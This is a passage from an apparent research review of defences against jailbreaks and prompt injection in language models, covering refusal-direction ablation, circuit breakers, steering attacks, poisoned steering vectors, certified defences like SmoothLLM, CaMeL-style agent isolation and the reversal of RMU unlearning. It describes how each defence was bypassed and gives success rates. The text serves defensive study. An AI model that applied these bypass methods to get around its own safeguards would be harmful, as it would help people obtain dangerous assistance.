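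The means may also be equal overall but differ within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. The retrained classifier probably picked up differences between men and women that remained within individual professions.

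For safety, the most serious limitation is that the means are averages over data the defender collected. An edit that equalises the means of harmful and harmless prompts in that data gives no guarantee about a prompt that an attacker has designed to be unlike them.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal by removing one direction, yet *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Both findings can be true if the 11 directions share a component, since removing it could disable all 11 kinds of refusal.

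*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* gives a reason to doubt that the usual method isolates refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and in how ethical the request is, as well as in whether the model refuses, so a direction fitted to the two groups mixes these differences. The researchers tested this on 12 models that developers had hardened against jailbreaks. Steering along ordinary fitted directions gave an average harmfulness score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitting the directions to many more prompts raised the score only to 0.46, but refining them based on which steered replies complied raised it to 0.70.

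A defender who edits the ordinary direction may therefore be editing a rough approximation of the direction that matters for refusal. But the refined attack still used only one direction per layer, so it does not show that refusal depends on several.

The direction also changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Derya and Sunar found that ablation weakened safety most when they took the direction from layers 17 to 22. Their attack prompts lay between the harmless and harmful prompts at layer 18, but by layer 32 the model's processing had moved them back towards the harmful ones. So controlling a prompt's position at one layer gives only limited control over its position in later layers.

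Even if refusal did run through a single direction, that would mainly help attackers, who could remove that direction to disable the safeguard. To prevent harmful replies, a defender needs a direction that every harmful reply depends on, and the experiments on refusal do not show that one exists.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers try to block harmful replies without finding such a direction first. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model uses the same internal representation to produce a harmful reply whatever attack prompted it. A defence that disrupts this representation should then work against attacks its developers have never seen.

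They train a modified copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for models that already refuse well, examples of proper refusals. If $h$ is the original model's activation on a text and $h'$ is the copy's, the losses for the two sets are

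$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert h' \rVert}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

The rerouting loss is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 4, 0), the copy can reach zero loss with (4, −3, 0) or (0, 0, 5). The retain loss keeps activations on the other texts close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two are weighted equally.

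The original results were impressive. This table gives attack success rates on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours, before and after the training.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | After | Llama-3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| The attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
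| Steering the activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Arbitrary input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, barely changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama.

The rerouting loss only moves activations away from their old direction on the training texts. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a vector at right angles to the old one can still point in any direction within a 4,095-dimensional space. The loss doesn't ensure that all of these directions are useless for producing a harmful reply.

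Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought the results for input embeddings looked too good. An attacker who can feed in any vectors, however large, should almost always succeed, so a success rate of 9.6% is one of the signs Athalye and colleagues had listed that the attacker's search has failed.

Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the search, without further tuning. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama, with no extra computation. They then generated 20 replies to each request over the course of the search and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. This brought the rate to 100% on both models. Counting any of 20 replies makes it easier for an attack to succeed, but someone running the model on their own computer can also keep the best of 20. When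 the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that the automated judge had wrongly marked one reply in 20 as harmful and three in 20 as harmless.

The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence made no measurable difference against it. Both groups of researchers describe embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for most purposes. The result matters mainly for models that people can download.

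Later attacks did not need that access. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests by searching for text prompts. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* also tested a circuit-breaker model that accepts images. The researchers used white-box access to prepare the attack but changed only the image, which raised the harmfulness scores from about zero to 0.81 and 0.92 on two of the judges. Zou and colleagues had reported that such models reliably withstood attacks through images. Steering the two text models directly produced scores between 0.70 and 0.95.

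These results undermine the premise that a model must use the representation that the training disrupts to produce a harmful reply. They fit a broader finding in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) that attackers can often change a model's activations without changing its behaviour.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield's detector flagged a prompt only when it found both a toxic signal and a jailbreak signal. It missed up to 53% of Derya and Sunar's attacks because a model could give a harmful reply without the toxic signal. The attack pushed that signal below its threshold in at least 98% of the prompts they generated, while the jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold in all of them.

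Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix this. Derya and Sunar tried 10 to 50 examples of each type and attacked each version. The attack success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew.

One of the recalibrations also raised the attack's best success rate against JBShield's steering component, from 30.7% to 38.0%. This component strengthens the toxic signal when it detects it, and weakens the jailbreak signal when it detects that one. Derya and Sunar describe the two adjustments as independent. Since the jailbreak signal was still high, JBShield should have been weakening it during these attacks. If so, the model could produce harmful replies despite the correction.

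Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for prompts whose internal pattern is unlike that of either ordinary harmless or ordinary harmful prompts. It measures how closely the activation aligns with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. For each of the two groups, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it calculates the distance

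$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}.$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations that are rare within the group. RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both groups, and leaves the model to refuse openly harmful requests. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. With that rate limited to 1%, it caught 81% of them.

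The best adaptive attack on RTV could suppress refusal for about 95% of the prompts but succeeded only 7% of the time, because it could rarely keep all 15 numbers normal as well. Suppressing refusal moves the activation one way along the refusal direction at layer 18, and looking harmless requires moving it the other way. The successful attacks took far fewer steps than average, which suggests that this conflict is weak for some requests and that more searching might not help much with the rest.

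However, 7% is not an upper limit on what gets through. RTV caught 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an existing attack in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield caught 77%. On another attack, AutoDAN, RTV caught 72% and JBShield caught 97%. Not every missed prompt would produce a harmful reply, but fluent jailbreaks get past RTV more easily than the attack that Derya and Sunar designed for it. They tested RTV on one model and did not try attacks through input embeddings.

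### AdaSteer against an attacker who can also steer

*AdaSteer* (2025) describes a defence that steers the activations at every layer and adjusts the strength of the steering for each input. It reports that the defence blocked 86% to 92% of jailbreak prompts on average across three models. The models still answered 91% to 98% of the requests in a test for excessive refusal.

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* steered these models towards compliance and recorded harmfulness scores of 0.50 to 0.88, depending on the model and the judge. An existing steering attack did about as well on two of the three models, so defeating AdaSteer did not require a new method.

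This break shows that steering towards refusal leaves enough of the harmful behaviour in place for another vector to bring it back, but it is weak evidence about what users could do by sending only text.

### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

Developers can unintentionally weaken a model's safety through steering, even when attackers cannot change the vectors. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three open models for two ordinary purposes, using vectors built from harmless examples. One vector reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B. The other encouraged replies in JSON, a format that programs can read, and raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B.

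Xiong and colleagues then ran automated jailbreak attacks that used only the models' replies. Steering raised the attacks' success rates to more than 80%, and to nearly 99% in some cases. They trace the effect to the first few tokens of the reply. Both vectors make the model more likely to begin by answering instead of refusing, and the rest of the reply tends to continue the same way.

A vector for compliance weakens refusal, as expected, but so does a vector for JSON, which has no obvious connection with safety. Refusal evidently depends on more of the activation than the "refusal direction". Defensive edits can also weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues found that projecting out a backdoor direction made their model more willing to help with harmful requests.

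### A projection check on shared vectors

Some users download steering vectors made by other people, or compute them from shared collections of example texts. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that an attacker can hide a jailbreak in such a collection. They took texts meant to produce a harmless vector, such as one that makes a model reply in Spanish, and replaced about 6% of the words that an attacker could alter, mostly with near-synonyms. The resulting vector usually had its intended effect, but also pushed the model away from refusal.

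With these vectors, between 20% and 55% of harmful requests succeeded, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean versions. A language model that screened the texts for harmful content or tampering flagged only 17 of 960.

The proposed remedy is to project the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ out of any untrusted vector before using it. On average this removed 82% of the increase in attack success, and the vectors remained about as effective for their advertised purposes. The projection barely changes clean vectors because they are nearly perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. Their cosines with $\hat{r}$ were at most 0.10 in absolute value, so the projection shortens them by no more than about 0.5%. The poisoned vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59.

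The remaining 18% suggests that some of the damage ran through other directions. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows that the defender will reject vectors too closely aligned with $\hat{r}$ and keeps the alignment below the limit. With a limit of 0.10, this attacker regained only 3% of the original increase, and no more than 9% with any limit they tried. But they tested only one model and one type of vector, and the attacker still targeted the refusal direction. A more thorough test would let the attacker search for any vector that produces harmful replies, since the check cannot detect one that works through directions perpendicular to $\hat{r}$.

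### What separates the defences that held from those that fell

Other researchers attacked the three defences in this table that failed, while the people who proposed the other three ran the tests themselves. CounterSteer also belongs with the second group. The difference in results may therefore be partly due to how hard the attackers tried.

| Defence | What the attacker could change | Best result for the attacker | Attackers |
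|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Input embeddings | 100% success | Outsiders |
| JBShield | Text | 64% success against detection, 38% against steering | Outsiders |
| AdaSteer | Activations | Harmfulness scores of 0.50 to 0.88 | Outsiders |
| RTV | Text | 7% success in the adaptive test | Developers |
| Projection check on vectors | Example texts | Regained up to 9% of the lost effect | Developers |
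| Separate control channel | Text or input vectors | Removed up to 19% of the steering | Developers |

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in the last row, shows how much depends on what the attacker can change. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives signals about the content of its reply through a separate channel. The part of the model that writes text can read the channel, but the text cannot alter signals an operator has set there.

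The researchers used the channel to make the model express a given concept, then searched for text that would stop it. The steering kept 88% to 92% of its strength, depending on how they set the signals. Ordinary prompt instructions kept only 26% of theirs on Qwen2.5-3B and 19% on SmolLM3-3B, two models with much more training. When the attacker could add arbitrary vectors to the input, steering through the channel still kept 81%. But attacks that wrote directly into the residual stream weakened it about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

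These tests covered concepts in general, not the refusal of harmful requests. The model normally fills the channel with its own predictions from the text, so an attacker might get around the protection by influencing those predictions. Developers have to build the channel in from the start of training, so they cannot add it to an existing model as they can a steering vector.

The attacker's task also differs between defences. Against RTV, the attacker has to suppress refusal and keep the prompt looking normal, but changes that do the first tend to prevent the second. JBShield imposed no comparable conflict, because an attacker could lower its toxic signal and still get a harmful reply. Circuit breakers left the attacker free to find any other internal route to the same output.

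Finally, the successful defences had narrower aims. The projection check only has to stop a vector from pushing along one known direction, and subtracting that component does so by construction. Zou and colleagues wanted to prevent harmful replies of every kind, which would have required blocking every route by which the model could produce one.

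## Do the guarantees cover the attacks people use?

A certificate's practical value depends on whether it covers real attacks, whether the proof's assumptions hold, and who or what decides that a text is harmful.

### Which changes the attacker may make

Certificates for text define an attack by how it changes a harmful request. Randomized ablation covers replacing a few tokens, and erase-and-check covers adding an ending of limited length. Neither covers a full rewording, such as turning a request to explain lock-picking into a scene in which a retired burglar trains an apprentice. The two texts may share almost no words.

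| What the attacker does to a 100-token request | Ablation, certified for 5 tokens | Erase-and-check, 20 tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 3 tokens | Covered | Not covered |
| Adds 20 tokens at the end | Not covered | Covered |
| Inserts one token at the start | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rewrites the whole request | Not covered | Not covered |

Cheng and colleagues (third row) describe an attacker who can replace, insert or delete tokens, but their proof measures the distance between two prompts as the number of positions at which they differ. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later word, so it can change almost every position.

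A larger radius would not solve rewording. An attacker who replaces every token can turn a harmful request into any other text of the same length, including a harmless one. A system that certified its refusal against that many changes would therefore have to refuse every prompt of that length. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

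### SmoothLLM's premise about how attacks fail

Some certificates also rely on an assumption about how attacks behave. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) presented *SmoothLLM* as the first algorithm designed to stop jailbreaks. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority.

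The idea came from an observation about suffixes found by gradient search, which look like gibberish and stop working when a few characters change. The certificate turns this observation into an assumption. It calls a suffix $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds otherwise. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a random copy has enough changes to stop the attack, the chance that the whole defence succeeds is

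$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 16 characters at random, so about nine changes fall in the suffix on average. If changing $k$ = 8 suffix characters is enough to stop the attack, the chance $\alpha$ that one copy stops it is about 78%, and a vote over ten copies raises this to 99%. If $k$ = 17, $\alpha$ is 0 and the guarantee disappears, because the defence changes only 16 characters. Voting also makes a weak defence weaker, since with $\alpha$ = 0.2 a vote over ten copies stops the attack only 3% of the time.

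In Robey and colleagues' tests, the defence cut the success rate of the gradient attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from about 50% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, it only halved the rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence multiplies the number of model calls by $N$ and makes ordinary prompts harder to read. Changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

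Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. Nobody can calculate gradients through random character changes, so they optimised the attack against an approximate version of the defence and then transferred it to the real one. As with other transferred attacks, its failure is weak evidence of security.

### The revised certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the premise on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attack success fell gradually, without dropping to zero at any particular $k$. They therefore replaced the premise with a weaker one:

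$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters changed}] \le \varepsilon.$$

The attack now fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed, and setting $\varepsilon$ = 0 recovers the main condition of the old premise. In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop gradient attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve to measured attack success,

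$$\text{success}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which falls below 0.05 at $k$ = 6. They then calculate that ten copies are enough.

This is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from existing attacks. Future attacks may be less fragile, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would already need a larger $k$. Their threat model also leaves out attackers who adapt to the defence, who could break the premise by searching for prompts that survive random changes. Erase-and-check does not have this weakness, because its proof restricts only where the attacker adds text and how much, and does not depend on the effect of that text.

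Averaging causes another problem, because the curve gives success rates across many attack prompts, whereas the vote formula requires the chance for one particular prompt. Voting stops nearly all attacks if every prompt survives the character changes 5% of the time, but the average would also be 5% if one prompt in 20 always survived and the rest never did. Voting would never stop that one prompt, and an attacker needs no others. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3% however many characters change, as one would expect if a few prompts always survived, although errors by the judge could produce the same floor.

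### An audit with plain-language attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six input-level defences against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and Discord. Most of the prompts used role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. Before looking at the data, they wrote down the premise each defence depends on and predicted the pattern of results if the attacks violated it.

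Without any defence, four of the six open models refused every prompt. Phi-4 complied with 24 prompts and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the average compliance rate across all six models was 13.3%.

| Defence | Premise | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing characters breaks the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | The attack is a block of text at the end | 13.2% |
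| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and filling the gaps removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks the attack | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | The attack is statistically unusual text | 11.5% |

The results matched the predictions. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because there was no added ending to remove. The perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials. Paraphrasing preserved the attack because the attack depended on the prompt's meaning.

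The small differences between the averages deserve little weight. Erase-and-check can only reject prompts, so it can't make a model comply more often, yet the measured rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with the defence in place. That rise must come from variation between runs or some difference in how the researchers implemented the defence. The largest reported increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, passed a conventional significance test, but one such result among 30 comparisons could be chance. It is safer to conclude that none of these defences consistently reduced the attacks' success, even though the attackers had not tried to beat them.

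The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it on attacks spread over four turns, and 42% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Each of the four models that had refused every single-turn prompt was jailbroken at least once. The monitor missed 88% of the successful attacks.

None of this contradicts the certificates, because the attacks did not meet the certificates' premises. Pratap and colleagues see an advantage in certified defences, because operators can compare the stated premises with the attacks they expect in practice. Most other defences leave their premises unstated, so someone has to work them out first.

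### Who decides what is harmful

Even against attacks in its certified set, a defence can fail if its classifier misjudges harm. Llama 2, used as the filter for erase-and-check, missed 8% of harmful requests with no adversarial text added, so an attacker could send those unchanged. SmoothLLM relies on its judge both in its premise about when attacks fail and in its vote. Robey and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes replied to a heavily altered prompt by saying it contained unrelated words and symbols, and that several common judges counted this reply as a jailbreak. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if the judge labels harmful replies as safe, the system can return one of them without violating the theorem.

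A better classifier would reduce these errors, but there are theoretical arguments that no filter can remove them all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a provider that wants to block outputs based on their meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden, and that the filter does not know which codes the user can reverse. Any innocent-looking output could then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that treated a text and its coded versions alike would have to block everything or nothing.

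The proof allows any code at all, which is a stronger assumption than most real situations justify. A code that matches one poem to one weapon design already contains the design, so its owner would learn nothing from the model. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem, but its output looks like gibberish, and a provider could block gibberish, though this would also affect some legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues accept that models often make mistakes when applying codes, though a model with a code interpreter makes fewer.

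They also appeal to Rice's theorem, the result in computability theory that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, such as being malicious. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but virus detection has proved difficult in practice too.

Their most practical argument is about what they call mosaic prompts, where a user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful on their own. A certificate that applies to one prompt at a time can be correct for every piece and still not prevent the harmful result.

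Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a similar conclusion about prompts. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. Text often has several equally natural next words, so an attacker can hide a locked request in the choice among them while the prompt still looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time opens the puzzle and follows the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

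The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. The theorem shows that some model defeats every fast filter, but they build that model for this purpose and call its behaviour contrived. Another of their theorems shows that even a filter slower than the model can fail when it checks outputs, but again for a specially constructed model and definition of harm. The results rule out a general guarantee for filters but don't show that filters fail on any model in use.

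These proofs also do not rule out defences inside the model, because the filters they cover cannot see its weights or activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve those internals. A model must recover a hidden request before it can act on it, and an internal defence might intervene at that point. This is a reason to study representation-level fixes, but not evidence that any existing one works.

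Supporters of certificates can still argue that a narrow guarantee removes a class of attack. Erase-and-check, for example, prevents attackers from using a short optimised ending to hide a request that the filter would otherwise recognise. The benefit depends on what else attackers can do. Granite 4.1 complied with more than half of the prompts people were already sharing, so blocking optimised endings achieves little for that model. It helps more with a model that refuses such prompts, because attackers have fewer alternatives.

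### A guarantee about actions

Proofs are more reliable when they concern a property that can be checked without judging what is harmful. For example, ordinary software can check whether an agent's action belongs to a plan that was fixed before the agent read anything an attacker could have written. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to build CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection.

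*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of CaMeL. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the email with the meeting notes and send a summary to Julie. An attacker has added a sentence to that email telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

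1. The planning model, which has not seen the email, writes a program with three steps: find the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the summary to Julie.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it as a value, labelled as untrusted. The planning model never reads it.
3. The quarantined model reads the attacker's sentence and may well be fooled by it. All it can do is return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary.
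4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient and the summary's label against the operator's policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it. It then sends one message, to Julie.

The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the inbox stays where it is even if the attacker's sentence fools the quarantined model. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information.

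The guarantee does not cover the content of the summary, which could contain a false date or a link to a malicious site. If the user had asked the agent to reply to whatever address the email gives, the attacker could have supplied the address, and only a policy could have stopped the message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's policies block. CounterSteer handles this kind of manipulation poorly. But someone has to write CaMeL's policies, which determine what counts as harm, just as a judge's instructions do for a filter.

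An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to anticipate what might appear, so its plan includes steps such as closing a cookie notice. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can then lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site, even though every action was in the plan. Policies help little because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues add checks by a second model and comparisons with the page's underlying code, but neither comes with a proof, and the researchers also designed attacks that target the weaknesses of both.

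A guarantee proved for one agent can also fail for a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The coordinating agent put a summary of the database records into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so it trusted a sentence planted in the database. It then emailed applicants' data to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

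The proposed protocol sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the new protocol. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defense, so the argument for the protocol rests more on its design than on the zero success rate.

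### What the separation costs

Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL vary widely. In their review, Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original AgentDojo tests, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL. Two later papers report lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. Both papers propose a rival system, and the tests used different models and set-ups, so the lower figures may partly reflect how well each team adapted CaMeL.

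Much of the drop in task success occurs because the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. The drop is smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those runs used no policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with policies and found that it completed 18 of 48 tasks, because the policies made many of them impossible.

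Some tasks conflict with the separation. An agent that installs software may have to follow instructions from a web page, which the design forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also describes label explosion, in which values from many sources mix until every value carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish them. The paper suggests that signed documentation from a known author could justify looser rules.

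Later designs allow untrusted text to inform the model but not to authorise anything. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives each source a fixed rank, from the operator down to the web, and uses a small program to choose the task and approve actions from trusted inputs alone. Shkolnikov proves this limit on actions, but the proof does not cover the model's written answers, so the paper measures how often they resist injections. Rewriting untrusted text as plain statements and labelling its source raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. Under adaptive attack the share was 87%, and the proved limit on actions still held.

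*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) puts the source labels inside the model. It adds a learned vector to each token according to its origin, and reduces the attention the model pays to untrusted tokens as it writes. Like steering, this is a representation-level fix, but the application supplies the label, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the text. The paper reports attack success near zero, and resistance to attackers with full access to the model. But the model learned how to treat the labels from examples, so these results are test evidence rather than a proof.

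### When the user is the attacker

All of these systems separate trusted text from untrusted text, and most treat the user's text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this can fail even with an honest user, who may paste in text that an attacker wrote. If the user is dishonest, most of the protection is lost. If someone asks CaMeL for help with a weapon, the planning model reads the request directly as trusted input, and an agent that carries it out faithfully still satisfies control-flow integrity.

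Labels that record the source cannot help, because a harmful question and a harmless one from the same user carry the same label. The questions differ in meaning, so the defender again needs a classifier or a model that refuses. Shkolnikov's design offers partial protection. It ranks the operator above the user, so a user cannot trigger actions that the operator has reserved. But in most jailbreaks the harm is in the text of the reply, which the proof does not cover.

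## Does ablation remove an ability or hide it?

Source labels and filters do not reliably stop a dishonest user from getting help with a weapon. Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model, so that it cannot give this help however the user words the request. Several methods that edit internal representations bring scores on tests of hazardous knowledge close to chance. However, a model would score just as badly if the knowledge were still in its weights but it could not use it, and an attacker might be able to restore that ability.

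### How RMU scrambles a subject

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which most later studies either attack or build on. The method needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on hazardous subjects, and the retain set of Wikipedia articles on other matters. The developer picks a random unit vector $u$, keeps it fixed, and trains the model on two losses:

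$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h' - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h' - h \rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activation for a token at a chosen layer, and $h'$ is the edited model's. The forget loss pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same long vector, whose length depends on $c$. The retain loss penalises changes to activations on other text. Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain loss. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers cannot process the enlarged activations well, so the edited model tends to answer hazardous questions with gibberish.

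Li and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. This table gives accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after RMU.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
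| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The edited models kept most of their general knowledge on average, though Zephyr-7B also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Linear classifiers trained on the edited models' activations predicted the correct answers only slightly better than chance. But these classifiers can detect only what the activations contain, and the knowledge could remain unused in the weights of later layers.

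### Why one direction can undo it

If the forget loss fell to zero, every hazardous token would have the activation $c\,u$, and the activations at that layer would contain no information about the original text. But training can achieve most of this reduction in loss without erasing much information, by adding a large multiple of $u$ to the existing activation.

Suppose the original activation is (2, 1, 3), $u$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $c$ is 50, so the target is (30, 40, 0). If training adds $50u$ to the activation, the result is (32, 41, 3). Its squared distance from the target is 14, down from 2,314, so the loss has fallen by more than 99%. But projecting out $u$ gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), the same result as projecting it out of the original activation. If training had instead replaced the activation with (30, 40, 0), the projection would have left (0, 0, 0), with nothing to recover.

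Because RMU uses the same $u$ for all the hazardous text in a subject, the added part lies largely along one direction, which an attacker can estimate from average activations. Ablating one such direction for each subject in the edited Zephyr-7B recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and 45% on cybersecurity, and made the model's replies coherent again. The rest of the loss might have remained because RMU removed some knowledge, or because it hid the knowledge in a way that a single direction did not capture.

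In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored an unlearned model's accuracy on biology questions by removing a separate direction at each layer. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Ablating a single direction throughout the network raised it only to 54.2%, so the unlearned model still contained knowledge that this simpler ablation failed to recover.

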